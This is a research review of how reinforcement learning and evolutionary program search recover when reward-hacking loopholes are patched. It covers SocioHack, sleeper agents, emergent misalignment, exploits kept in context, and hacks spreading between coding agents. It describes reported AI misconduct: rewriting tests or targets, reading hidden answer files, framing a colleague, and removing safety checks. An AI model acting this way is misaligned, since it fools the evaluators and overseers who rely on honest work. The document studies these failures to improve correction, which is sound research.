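The field has several standard measures of performance after a change. *Offline error* is the average gap between the best possible score and the best score found since the change. *Error before change* is that gap just before the next change. The *absolute recovery rate* is the average improvement since the change, divided by the improvement that was possible. A search that finds the best solution almost immediately has a rate close to 1.

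These measures can disagree about which search recovered better. Suppose the best possible score is 1 and two searches both start from 0.2 after a patch:

| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Best scores in five successive generations | 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 |
| Offline error, averaged by generation | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Error before change | 0.2 | 0 |
| Absolute recovery rate | 0.60 | 0.45 |
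| Generations needed to reach 0.9 | Not reached | 4 |

Search A improves faster, but only search B fully recovers. A study that reported only the speed of recovery would make A look better, even though A had stalled.

In a patch experiment, the experimenter should also calculate these measures from gold scores, so that rerouting doesn't count as recovery. The experimenter should report the hack rate too, to show how far recovery has spread. The measures usually follow the best solution in the population, and one intended program is enough to raise that score even if nearly every other program still contains the exploit.

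Temporarily increasing the mutation rate after a change can speed up recovery. In program search, this could mean asking the language model for complete rewrites instead of small edits. A higher rate makes the search more likely to escape an exploit, but it also disrupts programs that were already good.

Another method, called *random immigrants*, replaces part of the population with new individuals in every generation. For program search, the immigrants could be programs that the language model writes from the task description alone. Suppose a population of 100 receives 10 immigrants per generation, and one in ten of them solves the task as intended. While the exploit still works, programs that use it would outcompete nearly all of these immigrants, but new arrivals would keep the share of intended solutions at about 1%. After the patch, binary tournaments would need about seven generations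 to raise that share to one half. Without immigrants, the intended solutions might have disappeared before the patch.

Immigrants take up a tenth of each generation but may be worse than the programs the search already has. They also help only if the language model can solve the task from scratch reasonably often. They play much the same role in a population as an entropy bonus does in reinforcement learning.

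Some searches also keep a *memory*, a separate store of good solutions from earlier periods, and put them back into the population after a change. This works best when old conditions return. A patch usually creates a new evaluator, but programs that solved the task before the exploit appeared should still do reasonably well on it, though the engineer would need to rescore them first. A memory that also contains the exploit could bring it back immediately if the loophole reopens.

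## How do reinforcement learning and population search respond to the same patches?

The closest published comparison is by Liu and colleagues, whose software kept closing loopholes as reinforcement learning and EvoPrompt, a population search, found them.

### How SocioHack patches its rules

SocioHack, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, contains 72 simulated rule systems from areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. In each, a language model plays someone subject to the rules and writes a plan for earning as many points as possible. The 32 *historical* systems come from real regulations whose loopholes regulators later closed. Liu and colleagues removed the amendments that closed the loopholes and kept them as an answer key. The 20 *synthetic* systems contain planted loopholes, and the 20 *fictional* ones move the synthetic systems to invented worlds so that a model can't rely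 on memorized information about real institutions.

The model sees the rules, the scoring criteria and the current list of patches. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions the plan involves, what they lead to and how many points they earn. When a plan exploits a loophole successfully, Gemini writes a new rule against it in plain English, and the software adds that rule to the next prompt. The reward for each plan is

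reward = eligibility + rank

Eligibility is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if the plan is valid but does not beat it. Rank runs from 0 to 1 and compares the plan's points with those of the other valid plans in its group. A plan that violates a patch gets no reward.

Each method had the same budget of 60 attempts per rule system:

- **Reinforcement learning** trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, for ten rounds of six attempts.
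- **EvoPrompt** kept a population of plans. In each round it picked two of them, favouring high scorers, and had a language model combine them and change the result. The highest-scoring plans stayed in the population.
- **Iterative prompting** showed a model the growing list of patches but never changed its weights.
- **Best-of-N** sampled all 60 plans at once, without any new patches.

### Which method found more loopholes

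The main measure is *recall*, the share of loopholes in the answer key that a method's plans exploited.

| Method | Use of new patches | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | In the prompt | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| EvoPrompt | In scoring new plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Iterative prompting | In the prompt | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Best-of-N | None | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |

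The historical percentages are consistent with an answer key of ten amendments per system, which would mean that reinforcement learning found 196 of the 320 loopholes, best-of-N 172, EvoPrompt 171 and iterative prompting 137. EvoPrompt did no better than sampling 60 plans without any patches, perhaps because its first population came from best-of-N sampling.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained on three of the historical systems with five strengths of KL penalty. Recall on one system was 50%, 30%, 60%, 50% and 50% as the penalty rose. Since recall followed no pattern, it can probably vary by 10 points or more from run to run. Variation of that size should mostly average out over 32 systems, so reinforcement learning's lead on the historical rules is fairly believable. The gap of 0.44 points on the synthetic rules is too small to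 be meaningful.

On the fictional rules, EvoPrompt led reinforcement learning by about 7 points, and best-of-N beat both. Liu and colleagues point out that these systems concentrate on a planted loophole, so little is left to find once a method discovers it. That explains why reinforcement learning stopped improving, but not why it did worse than best-of-N. The patches may be the reason, since the two methods that put them in the prompt scored 51% and 52%, while the other two scored about 60%. A model that has just read a rule against the planted loophole may stop exploring variants of it that are also in the answer key.

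Reinforcement learning did much better on the synthetic and fictional rules when it trained on the historical systems first. The best checkpoint from that training beat direct training by more than 15 points on both sets of rules, which would also put it ahead of EvoPrompt. Choosing the best checkpoint inflates the result, but the gain still suggests that a model can apply what it learns about exploiting one set of rules to another, which a stored population of plans for one system can't easily do.

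A single plan can match several entries in the answer key, so high recall doesn't necessarily mean many separate exploits. One reinforcement learning plan for airline tickets matched nine of the ten entries. High recall also doesn't mean that the exploits would work. An automatic judge rated the feasibility of EvoPrompt's historical plans at 1.9 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.8 for reinforcement learning.

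### How much did changing the weights matter?

Liu and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's lead on the historical rules to its weight updates. Their best evidence is that iterative prompting found 59 fewer loopholes with the same patches.

Another of their experiments complicates this. On three historical systems, they undid all changes to the model's weights every three steps. The model still found 20 of the 30 loopholes, compared with 21 without the resets. Changing how randomly the model chose its words had a larger effect. It found 17 loopholes at a temperature of 0.3 and 24 at the more random setting of 1.5.

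The model may therefore need only a little learning at any one time, with the patch list in the prompt steering it away from what it has already tried. These were only three systems, and a difference of one loophole could easily be due to chance. Still, if long-term learning in the weights were essential, the resets should have hurt performance more.

The model mattered at least as much as the optimizer. When the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning runs with four other models, recall on the historical rules was between 46% and 52%, below EvoPrompt's 53%. They don't report EvoPrompt results for those models, so the two methods might rank differently on some of them.

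### How long the exploits survived

To compare how well exploits withstand patches, Liu and colleagues pooled the plans from all the methods and ran five rounds of patching. In each round they closed the most common loophole among the surviving plans, and a judge decided which plans still worked. Reinforcement learning's plans survived markedly longer than EvoPrompt's, although blocking a single loophole took a similar number of patches on average for both.

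The plans were fixed in this test, so neither optimizer could respond to the new rules. Closing the most common loophole first also favours whichever method produces more unusual plans. EvoPrompt builds new plans from the highest-scoring old ones, so many of its plans probably shared a loophole and failed when it was closed. That would be an advantage of population search for an engineer repairing an evaluator, because a few patches could eliminate most of the population.

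### Patches that miss the mechanism

The researchers also extended reinforcement learning from 10 to 100 iterations on five historical systems. The model found 219 loopholes in total, and the software added 198 patches. Every system's highest score came at iteration 50 or earlier, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end.

Many of the patches blocked the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism in place. Suppose a school's funding depends on its graduation rate, and the school raises the rate by pushing out weak students. A rule against expelling them blocks one method, but the school still gains whenever a weak student leaves for any other reason. Counting every student who enrolled would remove the incentive. In two of the five systems, those on drug patents and credit cards, later plans kept the structure of an earlier exploit and changed its wording to comply with the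 patches.

The count of 219 probably overstates how many different mechanisms the model found, since a reworded old exploit can count as a new loophole. In the last iteration, none of the attempts passed in four of the systems, and 17% passed in the fifth. Groups in which every attempt breaks a patch provide no learning signal. One iteration of six attempts is too few to conclude that training had stalled, but the results are compatible with either a model that was running out of options or an endless contest between exploits and patches. Liu and colleagues didn't extend EvoPrompt in the same way, so the two methods can't be compared over this longer period.

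### Why these results don't measure recovery

SocioHack's rewards push an optimizer only weakly back toward honest behaviour. Suppose that, in a group of six plans after a patch, four repeat the old exploit and get 0, one follows the spirit of the rules but earns few points and gets 0.5, and one uses a new loophole to set a record and gets 2. The average is 0.42, so the honest plan has an advantage of 0.08 and the new exploit has an advantage of 1.58. The patch makes the honest plan score higher than the old exploit, but training reinforces the new exploit 19 times as strongly as the honest plan.

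This may be a realistic model of regulation, where nobody can write a complete test of good conduct. But it means the best response to every patch is to reroute to another loophole. In contrast, Beigi and colleagues' complete tests gave full marks only for solving the problem, and their model went back to solving it.

Putting the patches in the prompt creates another difficulty, because a model can stop using a forbidden exploit after reading the rule even if it would still use the exploit without the rule in its prompt. Beigi and colleagues' copies were given no such notice and had to learn about the repair from their rewards. Removing the patch list from the prompt at the end of a SocioHack run would be an easy way to see how much of the change was in the weights.

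The comparison may also handicap EvoPrompt. Its published algorithm scores each new plan under the current patches but doesn't rescore the plans already in the population, so stale scores can keep a closed exploit in use, as they do in program search. The algorithm also doesn't list the patches among the inputs the language model gets when combining and changing plans. If the model really isn't given the patches, it can't use them to avoid the closed loopholes. A fairly simple change could improve EvoPrompt's results, so they aren't a good guide to what population search can do after a patch.

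Finally, the measurements count only exploits, not honest plans. People who checked the matching judge agreed with it on 93 of 100 plan-patch pairs. In three of the seven disagreements, the judge had counted a plan as an exploit when it only did what the patch required. That error rate is small for a study of loophole discovery, but the problem would be more serious in a study of recovery, because the judge would be counting recovered behaviour as hacking.

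SocioHack compares how well the two methods reroute to other exploits after a patch. Reinforcement learning rerouted better than population search on realistic rules but no better on planted loopholes. The experiment doesn't show which method would recover faster if the intended behaviour earned the highest reward.

### Evolution strategies and a reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with an evolution strategy, which searches by adding noise to a model's weights, and they report less reward hacking with the evolution strategy. Both methods trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions briefly, with a reward that depended only on length:

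reward = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

The training set had two questions, one of which was 3 + 5. The correct answer was a single character, but any other character got the same reward. Training ran for 1,000 iterations with four random seeds per setting, and the models were then tested on eight other questions.

KL divergence measures how far a model's behaviour has moved from the original. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when its KL penalty was 0 or 0.01, but not in the settings with a stronger penalty that the main results include. The evolution strategy never produced them, although it had no KL penalty. The table gives averages over runs that didn't hack the reward.

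| Method | KL penalty | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| Evolution strategy, less noise | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| Evolution strategy, more noise | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

The evidence that GRPO and the evolution strategy differ is suggestive at best. Qiu and colleagues don't report how many GRPO runs hacked the reward, and the table covers only eight runs of the evolution strategy. A method that hacks in as many as 31% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no hacking in eight.

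The task is also an unusual test of hacking because the exploit earns no more reward than the intended answer. An optimizer that starts from a model that answers correctly can get full reward by shortening its answers, so only accidental drift would lead it to nonsense. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the exploit earned more reward than most honest attempts, so training favoured it. An evolution strategy might well learn an exploit like that.

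Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies resist hacking because they optimise the average reward of many slightly different models. An exploit that works only for one exact set of weights won't raise that average much. Reinforcement learning samples one token at a time and can reinforce a symbol that happens to score well whenever it appears. They present this as a hypothesis, and it's plausible.

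If it is right, though, it could make recovery harder. The exploits that an evolution strategy did learn would be the ones that survive small changes to the weights, so after a patch nearly all of the 30 noisy copies would still use the exploit and get the same low score. The method learns from differences between the copies' scores, so it would have little signal to learn from. Nobody seems to have tested this. A low rate of hacking before a patch is useful in itself, but it doesn't show how long an established exploit would last afterwards.

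### What later studies of evolution strategies found

No later study appears to have repeated the hacking comparison, but researchers have repeated the comparison of accuracy, with different results. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' code for the evolution strategy and another implementation of GRPO. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic, the two studies report these accuracies for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

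| Study | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 13.9–14.8% | 37.3% |
| Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |

GRPO's accuracy was about four times as high in the second study, which suggests that the implementation or settings lowered its accuracy in the first. They could also have caused its tendency to produce nonsense, so the hacking result needs to be replicated with a well-tuned version of GRPO.

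Evolution strategies may also cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Abdi and colleagues kept training on Countdown and tested the model on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO, but with the evolution strategy it fell about 10% from its best level, and it kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off at around 200 iterations. The evolution strategy had also moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

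In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found that how well an evolution strategy kept its accuracy on earlier tasks depended heavily on the amount of training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, in that order. With 300 iterations per task, the evolution strategy clearly lost accuracy on earlier tasks. With 100, it was about as stable as GRPO on those tasks, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, still fell by 3.7 points over the four tasks, while GRPO's rose by 0.8. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

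This is the closest evidence on how evolution strategies respond when the evaluator changes during training. Greater forgetting could help after a patch by weakening the exploit, or it could hurt by weakening the skills needed to solve the task without it. But a patch lowers the score of one particular behaviour, whereas switching to chemistry doesn't penalize anything the model learned to do in Countdown.

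Larger changes to the weights also don't imply that an old behaviour has gone. Hoy and colleagues found that the evolution strategy moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, yet reached similar accuracy. They attribute most of this movement to a random walk in directions that hardly affect the task. An exploit could survive a lot of movement like that.

### Training and search on one evaluator

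Several recent systems apply reinforcement learning to the same problems as evolutionary program search, training the model on a single problem while it tries to solve it. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compares one such system, TTT-Discover, with OpenEvolve, using the same model and a budget of 25,600 attempts for each. The comparison isn't quite even, because many of OpenEvolve's answers were cut off when its long prompts left too little room for them.

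TTT-Discover both updates the model's weights and stores past solutions to build on, so an exploit could persist in either place. It chooses which stored solution to build on partly by the best score reached when building on it before. If a legitimate program once led to an exploit that scored 1.0, the legitimate program also gets credit for that 1.0. After a patch, the engineer would have to rescore the exploits and also recalculate the credit given to the programs that led to them.

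TTT-Discover's training objective also gives extra weight to the highest scores. In a group of 64 attempts with one success, GRPO gives the success an advantage of at most √63, or about 7.9. The upper limit in TTT-Discover's formula is 63, though the system restricts each update and the advantage would normally stay well below that. The extra weight would help an exploit take over before a patch and help a rare honest solution afterwards.

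*HarnessTTT* (2026) describes a system that trains one model to direct the search while a second, frozen model carries it out. The system beat OpenEvolve on all eleven benchmark tasks when both used the same frozen model. It also includes a critic because high scores can come from flaws in the evaluator.

These comparisons rank methods by their single best solution, and the top-ranked method may not have the lowest hack rate. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) compared an evolution strategy with a version that added the same kind of noise to the weights but never learned from the results. On a circle-packing problem, learning raised the average score but lowered the best one. Recovery from a patch depends on how often attempts are honest, which is closer to an average, so a ranking by best score could easily put the methods in the wrong order for recovery.

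Beck and colleagues' preferred method keeps the model frozen and stores only the best program so far. Every new attempt is an edit of that program, and the software never rescores it, so after a patch all later attempts could start from an exploit with a stale score. The repair would be cheap, however, since the engineer would have only one program to rescore and replace. (The researchers strengthened their own evaluators with extra checks after they saw reward hacking.)

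Flawed evaluators may also have affected earlier results. *AgentDiscover* (2026) reports that several evaluators from previous work allow reward hacking, and corrects them. Researchers therefore have flawed and repaired versions of the same evaluators, but none of these studies appears to have switched from the flawed version to the repaired one during a run and measured how reinforcement learning and evolutionary search recovered.

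## Does a return to intended behaviour mean the exploit is gone?

A return to intended behaviour doesn't necessarily mean the exploit is gone. A low hack rate shows only that a system rarely uses the exploit under the test conditions. The rate fell in Thaman's tightened tasks without any change to the models' weights, so whatever had led the models to exploit the looser tasks was still there.

Four things can remain after the hack rate has fallen, and each needs its own test:

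| What can remain | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the exploit | Ask the system how a program could pass flawed tests without solving the problem |
| A disposition to use the exploit when it pays | Reopen the loophole without announcing it, and compare the system with one that has never hacked |
| Wider changes in behaviour | Give the system unrelated tasks, with and without cues from the original training |
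| Copies in prompts, memories or archives | Search the stored text, then compare runs that keep it with runs that start without it |

### Knowing an exploit and being inclined to use it

A model can describe an exploit and still rarely use it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned open-weight models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the same three exploits as in Beigi and colleagues' experiment. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the fine-tuned models mentioned these exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But they rarely used them on programming problems without encouragement in the prompt. After reinforcement learning, the two Olmo models hacked reliably, while the two GPT-OSS models still rarely used the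 exploits.

Beigi and colleagues' repaired model can still explain exploits, but its rapid rebound is better evidence that it is disposed to hack.

A model's tendency to exploit a loophole can also depend on the prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two Qwen models whose training prompts included an instruction about the loophole. They hacked nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and almost never without it. An experimenter who changes the prompt while patching the evaluator could therefore attribute an improvement to the patch when it came from the prompt.

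Hacking can even disappear for a while without a patch. In several of Golechha and colleagues' longer runs, the reward collapsed to near zero, and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The researchers don't know why. A patch experiment needs an unpatched copy of the run for comparison, or researchers could mistake such a collapse for a successful repair.

The worry that training can hide a behaviour without removing it is older than these experiments. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to be deceptive, and the deception persisted through safety training. Because they trained the deception in deliberately, their result doesn't show how well a model would retain an exploit it found itself.

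### Misalignment after reward hacking

*Emergent misalignment* is harmful behaviour that a model learns from narrow training and shows in unrelated areas. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that reward hacking can cause it. They gave a model information about exploits, in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked. According to Golechha and colleagues, models that discovered the exploits later behaved badly in unrelated tests.

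*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model from MacDiarmid and colleagues was still misaligned in certain contexts after further safety training on human feedback. Testing with ordinary chat questions could miss this, so an experimenter should also test the model on the kind of work where it learned to hack.

Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment on four open-weight models and found less consistent effects. Most runs learned to hack, but misalignment, scored as the average of six tests, varied widely. The highest score among models that read about the exploits in their prompts was 6.4%. Among those that learned about them from documents, one run of the smaller Olmo model reached 12.8%.

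One test, in which the model could frame a colleague, accounts for 10.8 points of that 12.8% average. The model framed the colleague 65% of the time. In a second run with a different random seed, the rate was 39%. A control model trained with the loopholes closed also became slightly more misaligned, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from hacking. The synthetic documents may have contributed too, since they raised the scores of two other models before any reinforcement learning.

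*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found a narrower effect in a version of o3-mini that had learned to hack programming tests about 80% of the time under a weak grader. A copy that trained with a stricter grader hardly ever hacked. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which includes questions such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. But the hacking version was more likely to remove safety checks that conflicted with its objective and to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have.

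Neither result refutes MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used different models and training environments. But reward hacking doesn't seem to lead automatically to wider misalignment, and a single broad test can miss the changes that do occur. Beigi and colleagues also found that checkpoints with higher exploit-recognition scores were more misaligned on unrelated tasks. The scores and the misalignment may both increase with training, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

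### How much a little retraining can reverse

Some emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on standard tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it misaligned on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, then lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%.

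Wang and colleagues explain this through *persona features*, patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to types of character. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it down reduced misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adjusting a single feature could nearly restore a misaligned model's original behaviour, or make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

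If narrow training mostly amplifies a feature that the model already had, a small amount of further training could reduce it again. An equally small amount might then bring it back, so fast recovery and fast rebound could have the same cause.

The realignment was also incomplete. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The copy retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code.

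Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can survive much longer retraining. They took models that had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models then looked aligned on standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure-code data, such as one asking for an answer formatted as a Python string.

Mixing harmful and harmless examples from the start had a similar effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

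The two groups' conclusions about retraining may differ partly because Wang and colleagues retrained on code, the same kind of data that had caused the problem, while Dubiński and colleagues used chat. If so, a patch has an advantage over ordinary safety training, because the model keeps practising the tasks on which it learned to hack. This is still a guess, because both groups started from models trained on examples of insecure code, and Wang and colleagues didn't try to realign the model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning.

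Suppressing the relevant features during training isn't always reliable either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an earlier method that penalized misalignment features. By the second pass through the data, the network had rerouted around the penalty, producing the same behaviour in a different way. The paper's own method removes the relevant directions, and misalignment didn't return in a second pass.

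### Exploits stored in context and shared code

An exploit can also persist when nobody has trained the model on it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a collection of text games with deliberate loopholes. In one experiment, GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten Wordle games, with the hidden word stored in a file in the environment. The models kept a full record of earlier games in the series. They often played several games before they found and used the file, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again later in the series.

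The weights never changed, so anything a model learned during the series was in its *context*, the text it could see from earlier games. After a successful hack, that text showed where to find the answer and that using it had worked. Deleting the file would close the loophole, but a model that could still see its earlier hack might look for the answer elsewhere, so the repair also has to include clearing the context.

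The context may not explain all of the repetition, though. A series with one hack is more likely to come from a model that hacks often. Researchers could test this directly by running many series, waiting for the first hack in each, and then clearing the context in half of them. If cheating remained just as common without the old context, clearing it would do little good. Clearing also discards legitimate lessons, so an engineer might prefer to remove only the games that involved cheating. Any notes an agent had saved to a file would need the same treatment.

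Stored code can carry an exploit from one model to another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained models to exploit flawed tests, then gave those models' programs to other models as examples. After seeing ten programs from a model that mainly used the configuration-file exploit, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its own programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%. GPT-5.5 hacked in only 0.4%, and the rates for most open-weight models were also close to zero.

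GPT-5.5's rate was low partly because it covered only first attempts. When the model's first program failed and it received the error messages, it then hacked in 24.9% of cases. A model that doesn't hack on its first attempt can therefore still be disposed to hack after a failure.

The exploit could also outlast the model that introduced it. Hu and colleagues set up chains in which each coder received programs from the one before it, and on hard tasks some chains kept hacking after the original source had left. While hacks are still rare among the shared programs, their share changes at each link by a factor of about

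R = kθ/u

where k is the number of example programs, θ is the probability that a coder hacks after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u is the probability that it succeeds after seeing none. Suppose that k is 5 and θ is 0.1. If the coder can solve 40% of the tasks, R is 1.25 and hacks become more common. If it can solve 80%, R is 0.625 and they die out. Hard tasks therefore help an exploit to persist because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

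The loophole stayed open throughout these experiments. A patch would stop new hacks from passing, so software that shares only successful programs would no longer spread them. But programs that passed before the patch could remain in a shared memory with their old results. Someone would have to rerun or delete them, as with programs that have stale scores in an evolutionary archive.

### What should count as correctable?

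People can agree on all these measurements and still disagree about whether a system is correctable. Some may require only that its behaviour return to normal after a repair, while others may also require that the exploit not come back easily.

If the patch stays in place, a return to intended behaviour may be all an engineer needs. Knowledge of the exploit does no harm by itself, and a model that reviews code needs to recognise such tricks. Requiring a model to forget them would also be unrealistic, since it can learn how test software works from ordinary documentation.

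The argument for the stricter standard is that patches are often incomplete or temporary. Developers change their test software, give models new kinds of task and overlook loopholes. If the exploit returns whenever a loophole is available, developers have to write another patch each time.

Suppose model A recovers 20 steps after a patch, but frequent hacking returns 22 steps after the loophole reopens. Model B takes 100 steps to recover and 164 to relapse. If the loophole stays closed, A is clearly better because it spends 20 steps hacking, while B spends 100.

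Suppose the loophole occasionally reopens for 50 steps before someone closes it. Each time, A hacks for the last 28 of those steps and for another 20 after the repair, while B never returns to frequent hacking. A has then spent 68 steps hacking after one reopening, which is fewer than B's 100, but 116 after two, which is more.

The right standard therefore depends on how often loopholes are likely to reopen. Laboratories that train coding agents keep finding new loopholes, so resistance to relapse probably matters for them. Restored behaviour may be enough for a short program search that runs once on a well-tested evaluator.

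Golechha and colleagues' Olmo models learned to hack after only being shown text about exploits. An experimenter who applies the stricter standard should therefore compare the repaired model with one that has been told about the exploit and trained similarly, but never rewarded for using it.

### Noticing the loophole and reading the programs

Recovery can't begin until someone notices that the evaluator is flawed, and the flaw can be hard to notice. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded agent runs. The agents did legitimate work before they exploited anything, so neither a scan of the environment at the start nor a check of the final answer caught the exploit. The paper recommends combining checks for possible loopholes with detailed records of each run.

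Engineers may be able to predict which flaws deserve attention. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports 24 runs in which a small model trained against language-model judges with various flaws. The researchers recorded a score for each flaw before training, and this score separated the flaws that the model later exploited from those it didn't with an AUROC of 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The judge's false-positive rate alone had an AUROC of 0.937. However, such scores can only rank flaws that someone has already thought to test.

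The programs in an evolutionary archive are readable, which makes it easier to check whether an exploit remains. A model trained with reinforcement learning can also write readable programs, but these show only what it did on particular problems, and deleting them doesn't change its weights.

Reviewers still make mistakes even when code is readable. CacheCraft's exploit was only a few missing characters. The language models that Hu and colleagues used to review code blocked most hacks, but most of the models accepted more when they could see that a program had passed the flawed tests. Even the models that let through almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. A high score could similarly mislead someone reviewing an evolved program into accepting a hack.

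Comments in the code could help an exploit pass review. In Hu and colleagues' chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro coders, comments justifying the early-exit exploit became more common and more persuasive along the chain. A program search that keeps only what a reviewer approves could favour such comments too. Removing comments before the review might help, as removing puzzle labels did in ACES.

Reading a program's code works best combined with rerunning the program. Reading alone can't confirm a hack, because a suspicious line may never run, or the solution may be correct without it. Hu and colleagues count a program as a confirmed hack only if a detector finds a known exploit in its code and the program passes the flawed tests but fails stricter ones. Engineers can apply both checks to every program in an archive if they have a stricter evaluator and know what to look for.

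Nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers miss exploits in evolved programs, so the practical size of the advantage is unknown. The advantage also applies only to the stored programs, not to the language model that writes new ones. If that model is frozen, though, program search can't cause lasting misalignment in its weights.

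## How would a fair comparison be run?

A fair comparison would have reinforcement learning and program search learn the same exploit on the same task, then repair the evaluator in the same way for both. SocioHack gave its methods equal numbers of attempts, but a recovery experiment also needs both optimizers to be hacking equally often when the patch arrives. It could go like this:

1. Choose a task with several independent loopholes and a gold evaluator that stays hidden from both optimizers.
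2. Start both from the same language model.
3. Run each optimizer until half of its attempts are hacks.
4. Save the complete state of each run and make several copies.
5. Change the evaluator differently for each copy, without mentioning the change in the prompt.
6. Continue every copy for the same budget. At regular intervals, score a sample of its attempts with the original evaluator, the current one and the gold one.
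7. Reopen the loopholes in the copies that recovered.

### Choosing the task

*Countdown-Code* has most of what the experiment needs. In each puzzle, the model has to combine a set of numbers, using each one once, to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another that tests the answer. It can rewrite both, so it can cheat by making the test accept any answer or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The gold evaluator checks the answer against the original puzzle, which is quick and exact. An experimenter could close either loophole separately by restoring the original test or the original puzzle before scoring.

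Two of the paper's models ended up with different exploits. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which had first learned from worked examples that included a few hacks, hacked in 85% of its sampled attempts, almost always by rewriting the test. The 3-billion-parameter version, which had no such examples, hacked in 60% of attempts, always by changing the target. Closing the loophole each model relies on would show whether it switches to the other one. However, only about one in 2,500 of the larger model's hacks changed the target. With 1,024 rollouts per step, that is about one every three steps, so the larger model could take a long time to start switching.

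These puzzles may be too easy for program search, because a short program can solve small ones by trying every combination. Bigger puzzles with a strict time limit would prevent that, but they might be too hard for the policy. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as an attempt, because a policy usually answers one puzzle per rollout, whereas an evolved program is a general solver that the evaluator runs on many puzzles. Having the policy write general solvers too would be fairer.

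*SimHack* uses harder problems. Its two loopholes are in separate environments, but an experimenter could combine the environments because both draw on the same pool of coding problems. A program would then get full marks if it passed the real tests, a test function it had written itself, or the examples printed in the problem. Removing either of the last two conditions would close one loophole. But a search would need a separate archive for each problem, while a policy shares what it learns across all of them. Beigi and colleagues' test software is better still because it has three loopholes, so closing one leaves two that the search or policy could switch to.

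The experiment could also make hacks checkable by planting loopholes, as Roth and colleagues did in their games. Their software raises a flag whenever an agent reads a planted answer file or uses a planted bug. The flag catches an agent that reads the answer but could have won without it, which a gold evaluator would miss. It can't catch an agent using a loophole that nobody planted, so the experiment needs both the flags and a gold evaluator.

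Roth and colleagues report a *hack-free win rate*, the share of games won among those without a hack, but it would be misleading here. They found that most models hacked more on harder games, so the games without hacks are probably easier than average, and the rate overstates how well the model plays. Testing every problem with the loopholes closed would be better.

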